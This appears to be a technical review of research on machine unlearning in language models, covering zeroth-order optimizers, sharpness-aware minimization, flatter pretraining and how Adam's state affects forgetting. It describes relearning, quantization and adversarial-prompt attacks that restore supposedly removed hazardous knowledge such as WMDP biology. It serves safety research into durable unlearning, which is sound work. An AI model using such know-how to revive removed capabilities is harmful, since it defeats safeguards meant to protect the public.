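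For NPO on WMDP, Adam ran for 150 steps at a learning rate of up to 10⁻⁵, so it could move a weight by at most about 0.0015. If AdaZO's learning rate limits its steps in the same way, 400 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁵ could move a weight by up to 0.02. In the earlier rounding example, Adam's limit is about a seventh of the spacing between 4-bit levels, and AdaZO's is nearly twice that spacing. Real changes are smaller, especially for a zeroth-order method, whose noisy steps partly cancel. If AdaZO's steps were entirely random, they would typically move a weight by about 0.001. Adam's changes could be larger or smaller than that, so only measuring the weights would show which optimizer moved them further. Lang and colleagues don't report these distances.

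At the same learning rate, signAdam can move weights further than Adam because it takes a full-length step even when the averaged gradient is close to zero, while Adam takes a short one. For a weight whose gradients are pure noise, with β₁ at 0.9, signAdam's typical net movement over many steps is about 3.6 times Adam's, and signSGD's is about the same as Adam's. Larger movement would help explain why signAdam usually resisted quantization better than signSGD, but not why signSGD did better with NPO on the books.

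The team's explanation for the sign-based methods is less convincing. They argue that compressing the gradient acts as a "denoiser", mapping slightly disturbed weights onto the same discrete values. But signSGD and signAdam compress the update during training. The finished weights are not confined to the levels a 4-bit quantizer uses, so the compression doesn't directly stop later rounding from changing them.

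Smoothing may not explain the zeroth-order results either. A random shift of length μ, spread over seven billion weights, moves a typical weight by μ/84,000. With μ at 0.001, that is about 10⁻⁸, whereas rounding to 4 bits in the earlier example moves a typical weight by about 0.003. A larger μ or rescaled directions would narrow the gap. Randomized smoothing is a more direct test because it trains on the same kind of smoothed loss with better gradients. On MUSE, it resisted relearning less than the zeroth-order method did, so smoothing probably accounts for only part of the difference.

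The randomness of the steps may account for more of the durability. In a space of seven billion dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.00001, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. If the optimizer trains every weight and tries only a few directions per step, nearly all of each move is unrelated to unlearning. Zeroth-order training would then resemble adding noise to the weights while gradually correcting the damage.

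Siddiqui and colleagues tested noise directly by adding random values with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight of the original classifier and then fine-tuning it on the retain set. This method was among their most resistant to relearning, even though it never trained against the forget set. Its drawback was similar to that of zeroth-order training, since the classifiers that best resisted relearning had the lowest test accuracy. A noise control for language models, with the same total weight movement as the zeroth-order runs, would show how much the loss-based estimates contribute to that resistance.

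Some of the hybrid's results suggest that zeroth-order steps matter. When each cycle had 20 Adam steps but only 10 zeroth-order steps, resistance fell. With 10 Adam steps and 20 zeroth-order steps, the model forgot slightly less. Changing how often the optimizers alternated, from every 5 steps to every 100, made little difference. But the schedule with only 10 zeroth-order steps also reduced the amount of random movement, so its lower resistance does not separate the two explanations.

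In language models, distance from the original weights is by itself a poor predictor of how much relearning will recover. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, compared 30 models unlearned on TOFU, excluding those whose general performance had collapsed. The correlation between distance and the amount recovered was only −0.36, and −0.10 without the models made by their own method. One pruning method moved a three-billion-parameter model 192 units from its original weights and another moved it 162, yet the first model recovered more than three times as much after relearning.

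A better predictor was whether the changes fell on weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set, with a correlation of −0.78. Chen and colleagues explain that fine-tuning barely changes a weight whose input is inactive on the fine-tuning data. If unlearning edits weights whose inputs are active only on the forgotten material, retraining on other material leaves those edits in place. Zeroth-order steps spread their changes much more widely, which could explain the damage to the retain set.

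*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a related explanation. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the directions in which a model's activations vary most, and relearning easily reverses these changes. Changes in the minor directions are harder to undo. Nearly random steps might reach those minor directions more often than Adam's do, but Lang and colleagues did not examine which directions their optimizers changed.

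### Slow recovery and removal

Models unlearned with zeroth-order optimizers recover less during relearning, whether within 100 steps on MUSE or from 40 samples on WMDP. Showing that the material was removed would require comparing them with models that never learned it. MUSE and TOFU both provide such models, but Lang and colleagues compared relearning only among models unlearned with different optimizers. A damaged model may also learn everything more slowly, so low scores after 100 steps could reflect the loss of general ability that they found on the retain set.

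A wider search over learning rates might also bring more of the knowledge back. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B by retraining the model on 1,020 WMDP biology questions and testing it on 255 others. None of the methods prevented relearning once the search over learning rates was wide enough. The experiment did not test whether changing the optimizer would have helped.

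The optimizer used for relearning can also affect how quickly a capability returns. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a method designed to slow relearning when the retraining uses plain gradient descent. When the researchers instead used Adam to retrain unlearned versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, their method was about as vulnerable as existing ones. A model unlearned with a zeroth-order optimizer might therefore relearn slowly with one optimizer but much faster with another.

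## Sharpness before and during unlearning

Lang and colleagues tested their hybrid optimizer against sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which other researchers had already used to make unlearning last. Sharpness is how steeply the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Relearning and quantization both change the weights, so unlearning should be harder to undo if the forget loss stays low for weights near those of the unlearned model. The same reasoning applies to pretraining, where low sharpness may make a capability harder to remove later.

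### How SAM works

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced SAM to make image classifiers more accurate on new pictures. Instead of the loss L at the current weights w, it minimizes the worst loss within a distance ρ of them:

minimize over w: max L(w + ε) over all shifts ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Finding the exact worst shift would be too slow, so SAM treats the loss near w as a straight slope, L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + εᵀg, where g is the gradient at w. The shift of length ρ that raises this the most points along the gradient:

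ε̂ = ρ g / ‖g‖

Each update then takes two steps. SAM first climbs to w + ε̂ and computes the gradient there. It then returns to w and applies that gradient:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇L(wₜ + ε̂)

This leaves out a term for how ε̂ itself changes with w, which would require second derivatives. When Foret and colleagues included that term in an early trial, the results got worse. SAM needs two gradients per update, which roughly doubles the compute. Any optimizer, including AdamW, can apply the second gradient, and there are sharpness-aware versions of Muon.

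The loss ½(4x² + y²) is four times as curved along x as along y. At x = 1, y = 3, its gradient is (4, 3), with length 5. SAM first climbs a distance of ρ = 0.5 along this gradient, from (1, 3) to (1.4, 3.3), where the gradient is (5.6, 3.3). It then uses that second gradient to step from the starting point. At a learning rate of 0.1, SAM moves to (0.44, 2.67), while SGD would move to (0.6, 2.7). SAM's step is 40% longer than SGD's along the steep direction but only 10% longer along the shallow one.

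The two-weight network described earlier has flatter places for SAM to move to, unlike a quadratic, which has the same curvature everywhere. Suppose unlearning has brought the network's gate close to 0 while its store is still 5. Gradient flow stops there because the output is 0. SAM shifts the gate by about ρ before measuring the gradient, so the output is no longer 0 and the store also has a nonzero gradient. The gate then bounces back and forth across 0, and each step shrinks the store by a fraction of roughly ηρ² or slightly more. With ρ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.01, 1,000 steps shrink the store by about 12%. SAM therefore moves this network slowly from masking towards removal after gradient flow has stopped.

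### SAM on the forget loss

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treated unlearning as a contest with someone who will later retrain the model. They let that opponent shift the weights by up to ρ to undo the forgetting:

minimize over θ: max ℓ_f(θ + δ | D_f) + λ ℓ_r(θ | D_r), with the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

Only the forget loss uses the shifted weights. The team trained Zephyr-7B for 125 steps to unlearn biological knowledge, then retrained it on 20, 40 or 60 samples from the forget set, or on 20 samples for up to three passes. They averaged the results over five random draws.

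They also tried randomized smoothing, which Lang and colleagues later used, and three other ways of smoothing the forget loss. A gradient penalty adds ρ‖∇ℓ_f‖ to the forget loss, and the sum approximates SAM's loss when ρ is small. A curvature penalty penalizes changes in the gradient over a small step in the weights, and weight averaging averages the weights from several points late in training.

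The table gives percent accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing scores 25% and lower is better. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, before retraining.

| Method | Before retraining | 20 samples | 40 samples | 60 samples | 20 samples, 3 passes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26 | 43 | 61 | 63 | 63 | 44 |
| NPO + SAM | 26 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 41 | 42 |
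| NPO + randomized smoothing | 26 | 35 | 50 | 59 | 58 | 41 |
| NPO + curvature penalty | 25 | 38 | 56 | 57 | 48 | 43 |
| NPO + gradient penalty | 27 | 39 | 56 | 57 | 57 | 45 |
| NPO + weight averaging | 26 | 31 | 55 | 60 | 57 | 46 |

SAM did best or tied for best under every retraining budget, and every smoothing method beat plain NPO. SAM's advantage was largest under light retraining. After one pass through 20 samples, accuracy rose by 4 points with SAM and 17 without it. After 60 samples, it rose by 29 points with SAM and 37 without it. SAM made the suppression harder to undo, but most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights, because 60 samples could hardly have taught the model that much.

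SAM's benefit also depended on the unlearning loss. With GradDiff, accuracy after retraining for three passes through 20 samples was 47% with SAM and 64% without it. With RMU, it was 59% with SAM and 64% without it. Fan and colleagues point out that RMU changes only layers 5 to 7, while retraining can change the whole network. When they let SAM shift layers 1 to 7 instead of only the three being trained, the model became more resistant to retraining.

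On MUSE, models unlearned using NPO with SAM again recovered less than those unlearned using plain NPO, but they still recovered a lot. Both scored 0 on reciting the Harry Potter books before retraining. Afterward, the score was 58.4 with SAM and 67.5 without. For the BBC news articles, the scores after retraining were 51.5 and 56.6. On the books, SAM with a ρ of 0.001 gave no protection against recitation (a score of 70.9). Raising ρ to 0.1 lowered the recitation score to 53.0, but the score on retain-set questions fell to 23.9, from 35.5 at the usual ρ of 0.01.

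Like the random shifts in zeroth-order training, a ρ of 0.01 is tiny compared with how far retraining can move the weights. A single full-length Adam step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ moves seven billion weights by a total distance of about 0.84, or 84 times ρ. We can therefore infer almost nothing about a real relearning attack from the worst-case guarantee in the formula, and any protection has to come from SAM flattening the loss well beyond radius ρ. In the team's plots, the loss around the unlearned models does look flatter over a wider area.

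Flattening the loss can also make relearning look harder than it is, because a smaller gradient slows plain SGD at any given learning rate. Retraining each model at the learning rate that works fastest for it would show how much of SAM's advantage remains.

Adversarial prompts, which change the input rather than the weights, brought back much of the knowledge in the plain NPO model but none in the smoothed models, which were trained with SAM or randomized smoothing. NPO alone barely changed the model's probabilities for the first few tokens of an answer, and smoothing changed them more.

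Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, found a similar benefit in image classifiers, where adding SAM to several unlearning methods reduced recovery in relearning tests. They also got good results by training part of the network towards a *sharp* solution. Their method, Sharp MinMax, does this to the weights with the largest gradients on the images to be forgotten, and uses SAM to train the rest on the retain set. They reason that overfitting is useful for erasing particular examples, and they report that relearning then affects mainly the sharp part. A flat forget loss may therefore not be the only way to make unlearning last.

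### Flatter pretraining

Watts and colleagues used SAM during pretraining to flatten the loss, and studied how much of the pretrained ability survives fine-tuning. In over 80 pretraining runs, they trained models of 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens of web text. They then ran more than 3,500 fine-tuning experiments on code, mathematics, instructions and music.

A model that learns less will usually forget less, so the team fine-tuned every model at many learning rates and plotted the loss on the new data against the loss on web text. The best points form the model's learning-forgetting tradeoff, which shows how much earlier performance it loses for a given amount of new learning. In 60-million-parameter models pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on StarCoder, a collection of computer code, raised the web-text loss by 0.1 if the model was pretrained with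 SAM and by 0.5 if it was pretrained with AdamW, at the same loss on code, so SAM reduced forgetting by 80%. On average, a rise of 0.5 means the model gives the correct next token about 39% less probability than before, and a rise of 0.1 means about 10% less.

The SAM models were no better to begin with, and some were slightly worse. SAM's advantage also held among models with equal pretraining loss, so SAM wasn't just acting like a shorter training run. SAM used about twice as much computation per token, but training with AdamW on twice as many tokens would probably not have eliminated SAM's advantage, because AdamW's models became more fragile with longer pretraining. The gains were smallest on Tülu-3, a set of instructions and answers that is probably closer to the pretraining text.

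Ordinary learning-rate settings had a similar effect. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, each step along a direction of curvature λ multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. Once λ exceeds 2/η, the steps overshoot by more each time, so training tends to keep the largest curvature near or below that limit. Raising the learning rate tenfold lowers the limit to a tenth. This argument is only a rough guide for Adam, which rescales each weight's step.

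In the 60-million-parameter models, raising AdamW's peak learning rate during pretraining improved the tradeoff up to 3 × 10⁻³, the highest rate tried and ten times the rate that gave the lowest pretraining loss. A high pretraining rate therefore reduced later forgetting, whereas a high rate during fine-tuning tends to increase it.

Developers usually end pretraining with an annealing phase, in which the learning rate falls. When the team held the rate constant until this phase, annealing over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but annealing over the last 5% gave the best tradeoff. In a workshop version of the paper, Watts and colleagues found less forgetting with this kind of schedule than with a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually through most of the run. Using SAM only during annealing kept much of its benefit and increased pretraining compute by about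 10%, compared with 100% for using it throughout.

Quantization also degraded the flatter models less. For 60-million-parameter models trained on 24 billion tokens, rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the loss by 0.08 with SAM and 0.14 with AdamW. With much longer training, the increase with AdamW was two to three times that with SAM. Higher peak learning rates and shorter annealing also reduced the damage from quantization. Adding random noise to the weights gave the same pattern.

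The largest test used OLMo-2-1B, an open model that had already been trained on four trillion tokens. The team trained it on another 50 billion with either AdamW or SAM. The AdamW version averaged 43.2 on ten benchmarks and the SAM version 42.9. After rounding to 4 bits, they averaged 38.9 and 40.6. If both drops are measured from AdamW's 43.2, SAM's was 40% smaller. Most of the difference came from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, on which the 4-bit AdamW model scored 21.6 and the 4-bit SAM model 35.2. On the other nine benchmarks, the average drop was 2.3 points for AdamW and 1.9 for SAM.

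After fine-tuning, the version trained with SAM had forgotten 31% less on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on Tülu-3. The paper contradicts itself about the music dataset, because its results section reports an improvement on all four datasets but its conclusion excludes music.

To find out why SAM helped, Watts and colleagues measured the curvature of the pretraining loss along the direction in which fine-tuning had moved the weights. The curvature was lower after SAM and after pretraining at higher learning rates. They attribute the reduced forgetting to this lower curvature rather than to the weights moving a shorter distance. Their formula for predicting forgetting, half the squared distance moved times the curvature, usually gave too high an estimate, especially when fine-tuning used a high learning rate. They ran no relearning tests, so the results don't show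 whether the forgotten material was gone or only masked.

### When the protected capability is unwanted

SAM makes the loss it flattens less sensitive to later weight changes. Fan and colleagues applied it to the forget loss, which made the unlearning harder to reverse, and Watts and colleagues applied it to the pretraining loss, which made what the model had learned harder to damage. But a model can also learn things from web text that a developer later wants to remove, and SAM does not treat these differently from the rest. If pretraining cuts the curvature along some direction to a quarter, unlearning has to move the weights twice as far along it to raise the loss by the same amount.

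The two-weight network illustrates how moving the weights further might make unlearning more thorough. Its original weights, (5, 1), give an output of 5. The flattest weights with the same output are (√5, √5), where the curvature is 10 instead of 26. When gradient flow trains the network to output 0, reaching 1% of the old output takes about 50 times as long from the flat weights as from the original ones. By then both flat weights have shrunk to 0.22, whereas from (5, 1) the first weight is still 4.90. Relearning 99% of the old output then takes about five times as long if the network started from the flat weights. In this network, flatness makes unlearning much slower but brings it closer to removal. In a large model, a developer might stop long before that point, because moving the weights so far could damage too many other capabilities.

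No known experiment on a language model tests whether flatter pretraining makes an unwanted capability harder to remove. The closest experiment used image classifiers. Tang and Khanna pretrained them with SGD, SAM or adaptive SAM (which scales SAM's weight perturbation to the size of each weight), then made them unlearn about 5% of their training images. They scored each resulting model by comparing its accuracy on the forgotten, retained and new images with that of a model retrained without the forgotten ones.

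The effect of the pretraining optimizer varied with the unlearning method and the dataset. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, unlearning by gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set scored 81.8 after pretraining with SGD, 72.8 after SAM and 84.8 after adaptive SAM with ρ = 0.1. With another method, SalUn, SAM scored highest at 78.5, followed by SGD at 74.9 and adaptive SAM at 74.0. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the pretraining optimizer made little difference.

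Even the drop in the combined score from 81.8 to 72.8 may reflect damage to the other pictures rather than SAM having protected the unwanted ones. In a separate test of whether the forgotten pictures still looked like training data, the SAM-pretrained model did slightly better than the SGD one, with 38.4% still identified as training pictures compared with 42.1%. Forgetting particular pictures is also different from losing a skill that draws on many documents. A direct test could be to take the two versions of OLMo-2-1B, unlearn the same hazardous knowledge from each until they score equally on it, and then compare how much general ability each has lost and how fast the knowledge returns.

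## Momentum and Adam state carried over from earlier training

Pretraining affects later fine-tuning through the weights, and can also affect it through the optimizer's state. Adam stores averages of past gradients, and if a developer keeps these when switching to new data, the first fine-tuning steps depend partly on gradients from the old data. Even if the averages are reset, momentum makes each step depend on gradients from several steps earlier, when the weights were different.

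Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, found that in small language models, momentum built up during the new task mattered far more than momentum inherited from the old one. The models mostly lost the tendency to give the old answers at all, rather than the ability to tell them apart.

### Confusion and leakage

Suppose a model has learned to answer a certain kind of question with one of two words, and then learns another task. Its loss on the old questions can rise because it mixes up the two words, or because it gives probability to other words instead. Ruscio and colleagues call these confusion and leakage. If S is the set of old answers and y is the correct one for question x, then

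−log p(y | x) = −log p(y | x, S) − log p(S | x)

The first term on the right, confusion, depends on how probable the correct answer is among the old answers. The second, leakage, depends on the probability that the model gives one of the old answers.

For example, a model might give the right answer a probability of 60%, the wrong one 30% and all other words 10%. Its loss is 0.51, of which 0.41 is confusion and 0.11 is leakage, after rounding. If the probabilities change to 9%, 1% and 90%, confusion falls to 0.11 and leakage rises to 2.30. The model has become better at choosing between the two answers, but it now rarely gives either.

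The researchers trained three small models, Pythia-410M, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen3-0.6B, to label the sentiment of film reviews from the SST-2 dataset. After 600 updates, they switched to labeling the topics of news stories from AG News and trained for another 128 updates. They kept Adam's moments and step count across the switch. They ran each model with three random seeds and two sets of news-topic labels, only one of which overlapped with the sentiment labels, for a total of 18 runs.

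Leakage rose in all 18 runs, and confusion fell in 16 of them. The table gives the average change over three seeds, measured on 128 film reviews. A rise of 1 divides the probability by about 2.7.

| Model | News labels | Change in confusion | Change in leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | separate | −0.41 | +5.37 |
| Pythia | shared | +0.34 | +0.65 |
| SmolLM2 | separate | −0.27 | +1.35 |
| SmolLM2 | shared | −0.21 | +0.27 |
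| Qwen3 | separate | −0.48 | +7.14 |
| Qwen3 | shared | −0.49 | +2.06 |

Leakage was worse with separate labels in all nine pairs of runs. But the instructions for the news task changed along with the labels, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

The pattern looks like masking. In one Pythia run with separate labels, accuracy on the film reviews fell from 87% to zero because another word always had a higher probability than the right answer. But when the researchers compared only the two sentiment labels, the model still gave the right one a higher probability for 81% of the reviews. This resembles the suppressor that Yoon and colleagues found in TOFU, which worked mainly by keeping the model from starting its answer.

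The models did lose some of the underlying skill, though. Accuracy between the two sentiment labels fell in 11 of the 12 Pythia and SmolLM2 runs, even though confusion fell in 10 of them. Confusion depends on how confident the model is, so it can fall if the model becomes less sure of its mistakes. In another Pythia run, accuracy between the two labels was 47% before the model learned the sentiment task, 83% afterward and 69% after the news task, so the model kept about three fifths of its gain. Ruscio and colleagues did not retrain their models on film reviews, so they don't show how quickly the lost answers would return.

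### Past gradients in each update

To find out what caused the leakage, the researchers split each Adam update into two parts. In the first moment, β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ, the first term holds gradients from earlier steps, which they call history, and the second holds the current gradient. Adam scales both terms by the same factor for each model weight, so the update is the sum of a history part and a current part. With β₁ at 0.9, the current gradient's coefficient is only 0.1, so nine tenths of a gradient's influence on the model comes after the step that produced it.

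The team then replayed 13 of the runs. At every update, they calculated the gradient of the old task's leakage and took its dot product with each part of the update. This gives a linear estimate of how much that part changes the leakage. The table gives the totals over 128 updates for five of the replays, measured on 32 film reviews. The remainder is mostly due to curvature, which a linear estimate ignores.

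| Run | Change in leakage | History | Current gradient | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, separate labels | +4.54 | +4.59 | −0.68 | +0.62 |
| Pythia, shared labels | +0.14 | +0.67 | −1.13 | +0.60 |
| SmolLM2, separate labels | +1.88 | +1.86 | −0.20 | +0.21 |
| Qwen3, separate labels | +10.54 | +11.18 | −2.71 | +2.06 |
| Qwen3, shared labels | +1.25 | +2.33 | −2.20 | +1.12 |

In all 13 replays, history raised leakage and the current gradient lowered it. The estimates are not always accurate. In the second row of the table, the two estimated effects add up to a fall of 0.46, but leakage rose.

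Among past gradients, those from 5 or more steps earlier raised leakage in all 13 replays, while those from the last 4 steps lowered it in 12. In the first run in the table, gradients 1 to 4 steps old contributed −0.65, those 5 to 16 steps old +3.38, and older ones from the news task +1.84. With β₁ at 0.9, these groups make up about 31%, 42% and 17% of the update, so the oldest group had a large effect for its weight.

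New-task gradients lower leakage when they are fresh but raise it ten steps later, possibly because of overshooting. Momentum can carry the weights past the point where the new task's loss is lowest, and the newest gradients then point back toward it. Ruscio and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they caution that the age pattern does not prove that staleness causes the harm.

The replays also show a limit of the quadratic formula for forgetting. The formula leaves out the slope of the old task's loss, which is no longer close to zero once fine-tuning has moved the weights. In a sample of Pythia and SmolLM2 updates, 19 raised the old task's loss by more than 0.05 in a single step and passed the team's numerical checks. The slope accounted for most of the increase in 17 of these, and curvature also contributed substantially in the other two.

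### Resetting the momentum

The replays show which gradients accompanied leakage, but not what would have happened without those gradients. The researchers therefore paused training, set the first moment (momentum) to zero in one copy, and compared it with a copy that kept its momentum. Both copies kept the second moment and the step count.

Resetting the first moment this way shortens the next step. After hundreds of steps, Adam's bias correction has almost no effect, so it doesn't compensate for the emptied average. The first moment is then only a tenth of the current gradient, and if successive gradients agree, the step is a tenth of its usual length. The team lengthened the first step after the reset to match the other copy's, so the two steps differed only in direction.

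The immediate effect of keeping momentum varied between seeds. At the eighth update of one SmolLM2 run, the copy that kept its momentum got worse on the old task by 0.080, while the reset copy improved by 0.036. At the same update with another seed, both copies improved, but the one with momentum improved more.

The longer comparison, in which the team reset the momentum after 8, 32 or 64 updates and trained each copy for 32 more, gave more consistent results. Averaged over the three starting points, the reset lowered the final old-task loss in all six Adam runs, by a mean of 0.127 for Pythia and 0.267 for SmolLM2. In Pythia, leakage fell by 0.227 while confusion rose by 0.100. Ordinary accuracy on the film reviews rose by 6.3 percentage points, but accuracy between the two sentiment labels rose by only 0.1, so the reset had brought back the tendency to answer without improving the model's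 judgement.

However, the reset copies may simply have learned less of the new task. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers compared Pythia copies with the same new-task loss. With the reset, the old-task loss was 0.004 higher at a new-task loss of 0.75 and 0.026 lower at a new-task loss of 1.0.

The length of the later steps could explain this. The researchers matched only the first step, and the first moment takes time to build up again. If every gradient were identical, the second step after the reset would have 19% of its normal length and the tenth would have 65%. Over 32 updates, the reset copy would fall short by about eight full steps. Real gradients vary, so the shortfall would be smaller, but it would still reduce both learning and forgetting. Matching the length of every step would separate the effect of old gradients from that of moving the weights less.

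Ruscio and colleagues also tested the effect of leaving out momentum from the start of training. In separate runs, they compared Adam and SGD with and without momentum on the same two tasks. The table gives averages over three seeds, except for SmolLM2 with SGD and momentum, which has two because one run failed to learn the first task.

| Optimizer | Pythia: rise in old-task loss | Pythia: new-task loss | SmolLM2: rise in old-task loss | SmolLM2: new-task loss |
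|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.63 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Adam without momentum | 1.16 | 0.59 | −0.13 | 0.39 |
| SGD with momentum | 1.08 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| SGD | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Forgetting was greater with momentum in all four comparisons, but the evidence is weak. With Adam, the rise in Pythia's old-task loss ranged from 0.68 to 2.84 depending on the seed. In SmolLM2, where momentum seems to matter most, Adam with momentum also used a learning rate four times as high as Adam without it. Momentum can contribute to forgetting, but it is not necessary, since SGD without momentum also caused substantial forgetting.

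### Using momentum to choose which weights to train

Momentum can also help preserve a model's existing knowledge if the optimizer uses it to select which weights to update. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed MoFO, a version of Adam that updates only the weights with the largest momentum (first moment) at each step, usually 5% to 15% of each weight matrix.

Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on mathematics problems with ordinary Adam raised its score on the GSM8K benchmark from 13.7 to 49.4, but lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 42.0 to 36.6. With MoFO, the model scored 47.7 on GSM8K and 42.7 on MMLU, so it learned nearly as much mathematics without losing general knowledge.

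The table compares momentum with other ways of picking the weights, to show what momentum contributed. The three selective versions updated 10% of the weights at each step. The last column averages MMLU with tests of common sense and programming.

| Weights updated at each step | GSM8K | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.7 | 43.9 |
| All | 49.4 | 38.3 |
| Random choice | 35.0 | 44.0 |
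| Largest current gradients | 40.2 | 45.2 |
| Largest momentum | 45.4 | 45.5 |

Even updating randomly chosen weights preserved general ability, so most of the protection came from changing fewer weights at a time. Choosing weights by momentum mainly helped the model learn the new task, probably because an average over many batches is a better guide to which weights matter than a single noisy gradient. These results do not conflict with Ruscio and colleagues' finding that old gradients raise leakage, because MoFO was not compared with a version of Adam without momentum.

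Chen and colleagues also found that MoFO left the model closer to its original weights than the other methods they compared. That is an advantage for preserving a capability but could be a drawback for unlearning, since Siddiqui and colleagues found that image classifiers relearned more easily when they had stayed close to their original weights.

### Small gradients that become large steps

Adam's second moment can also cause leakage, by enlarging very small gradients. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, studied this in the output layer, where each token has its own row of weights, called its output embedding. The model scores a token by multiplying its row by the vector h that the rest of the network produces. For token t, the gradient of the loss is

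∂L/∂wₜ = (pₜ − 1[t = y]) h

where wₜ is the token's row, pₜ is the probability the model gives it, and 1[t = y] is 1 if t is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. A token that never appears in the new data is never correct, so every gradient pushes its score down. Each push is tiny because pₜ is tiny. But the pushes mostly agree, and Adam divides by the square root of the second moment, which is equally tiny. The row therefore moves at nearly the full learning rate, as if the gradient were large.

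The constant ε in Adam's denominator could prevent this, but its usual value of 10⁻⁸ is too small. When √v̂ is 5 × 10⁻⁸, a typical figure for the output layer in these models, a weight still takes 83% of its full step. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ cuts that to 0.05%. Rows for tokens that often appear in the new data have larger gradients, so the larger ε shrinks their steps much less.

Han and colleagues made this change to the output layer alone while training eight models, of 160 million to 12 billion parameters, on Korean text. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English and computer code. In the seven larger models, the change reduced forgetting by 39% to 68% without clearly slowing the learning of Korean. This range leaves out the smallest model, which was unstable at its best learning rate. The change helped less when the new data used familiar words, reducing forgetting by only 6%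 to 15% in three models fine-tuned on English instructions.

This could explain part of the leakage in the film-review experiments, which used separate news labels, so the old answers were never correct in the new task. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because if one-sided pushes on the output layer were the main cause, the current gradient should have raised leakage too. Ruscio and colleagues found that it lowered leakage in every replay.

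The change in the output layer is also harder to undo than a simple suppressor would be. Han and colleagues removed the shared drift from the rows of absent tokens after training, but recovered less than 5% of the lost performance. They found that other changes in the same rows had partly compensated for the drift, so removing it alone left the model unbalanced. Preventing the drift during training worked much better. They did not test relearning, which might work better than a direct edit because it can adjust the rows and the rest of the network together.

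### How long inherited state lasts

When a developer switches to new data without clearing Adam's state, the old averages fade at a rate set by β₁ and β₂. After t steps, a fraction βᵗ of the old average is left:

| Decay rate | After 10 steps | After 128 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.0001% | nothing |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.1% | nothing |
| 0.99 | 90% | 28% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 88% | 37% |

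With the usual β₁ of 0.9, the old first moment falls below 1% of its original size after 44 steps, so inherited momentum had little effect in the film-review experiments. Across the 13 replays, it changed leakage by between −0.037 and +0.128. In the Pythia run where leakage rose by 4.54, it contributed 0.017. Clearing the first moment only at the switch to the news task would have made little difference, because almost all the harmful momentum built up after the switch.

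The second moment can last much longer. Ruscio and colleagues used a β₂ of 0.99, which left 28% of the old average at the end of the news task. The value Kingma and Ba suggest, 0.999, would have left 88%. Ruscio's team never compared runs with and without the inherited second moment, so the experiments don't show how much it mattered.

The alternative is to start with a fresh Adam, whose first step is unusually large. Kang and Lee (2024), in *Continual Learning of Numerous Tasks from Long-tail Distributions*, explain why. After one step, the corrected first moment is simply the gradient g, and the corrected second moment is g². The update is therefore

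η g / (√g² + ε) ≈ η sign(g)

When Adam starts with fresh state, its first step moves every weight with a gradient well above ε by about the full learning rate, including weights that matter little for the new task but a lot for earlier ones. From the second step on, a weight's steps get shorter when its gradients differ between batches. If a weight's second gradient is equal in size and opposite in sign to its first, its second step is about 5% of the learning rate.

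Keeping the old second moment avoids this uniform first step, but the learning rate no longer limits how far a weight can move in one step. Suppose β₂ is 0.999 and the new task's gradients are steady and ten times as large as the old ones. The first moment adjusts within a few dozen steps, while the second moment adjusts much more slowly, so steps grow to about five times the learning rate. If the new gradients are ten times smaller, the steps start at no more than about a tenth of the learning rate and stay short for hundreds of updates. Two runs with the same learning rate can therefore change the weights by very different amounts, depending on whether Adam kept its state.

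### Why long training runs show no difference

In long runs, any such effect has time to disappear. *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024) describes further training a model pretrained on 8 trillion tokens. Over another 300 billion tokens, loading the old optimizer state instead of starting afresh made a negligible difference to benchmark accuracy. If each step covers about 2 million tokens, a run of that length takes about 150,000 steps. Even with a β₂ of 0.999, the contribution of the inherited second moment would fall below 1% of its initial value within the first 5,000 steps.

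Loss can still spike at the start of training. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) cleared Adam's state whenever they switched a model to new text. When they also started at a high learning rate, the loss on both old and new text briefly jumped, which they attribute to the high rate combined with noisy gradients and the missing state. Raising the learning rate gradually from zero prevented the jump, but by 50 billion tokens the models with and without this warm-up were about equally good.

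These results provide little evidence about unlearning, which can finish before the old optimizer state has faded. Fan and colleagues unlearned biological knowledge in 125 steps, and Zhou and colleagues reduced mathematical ability in 50. With a β₂ of 0.999, an inherited second moment would keep 88% of its value after 125 steps and 95% after 50. Benchmark accuracy also cannot show what is left in the weights.

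### Keeping the second moment on purpose

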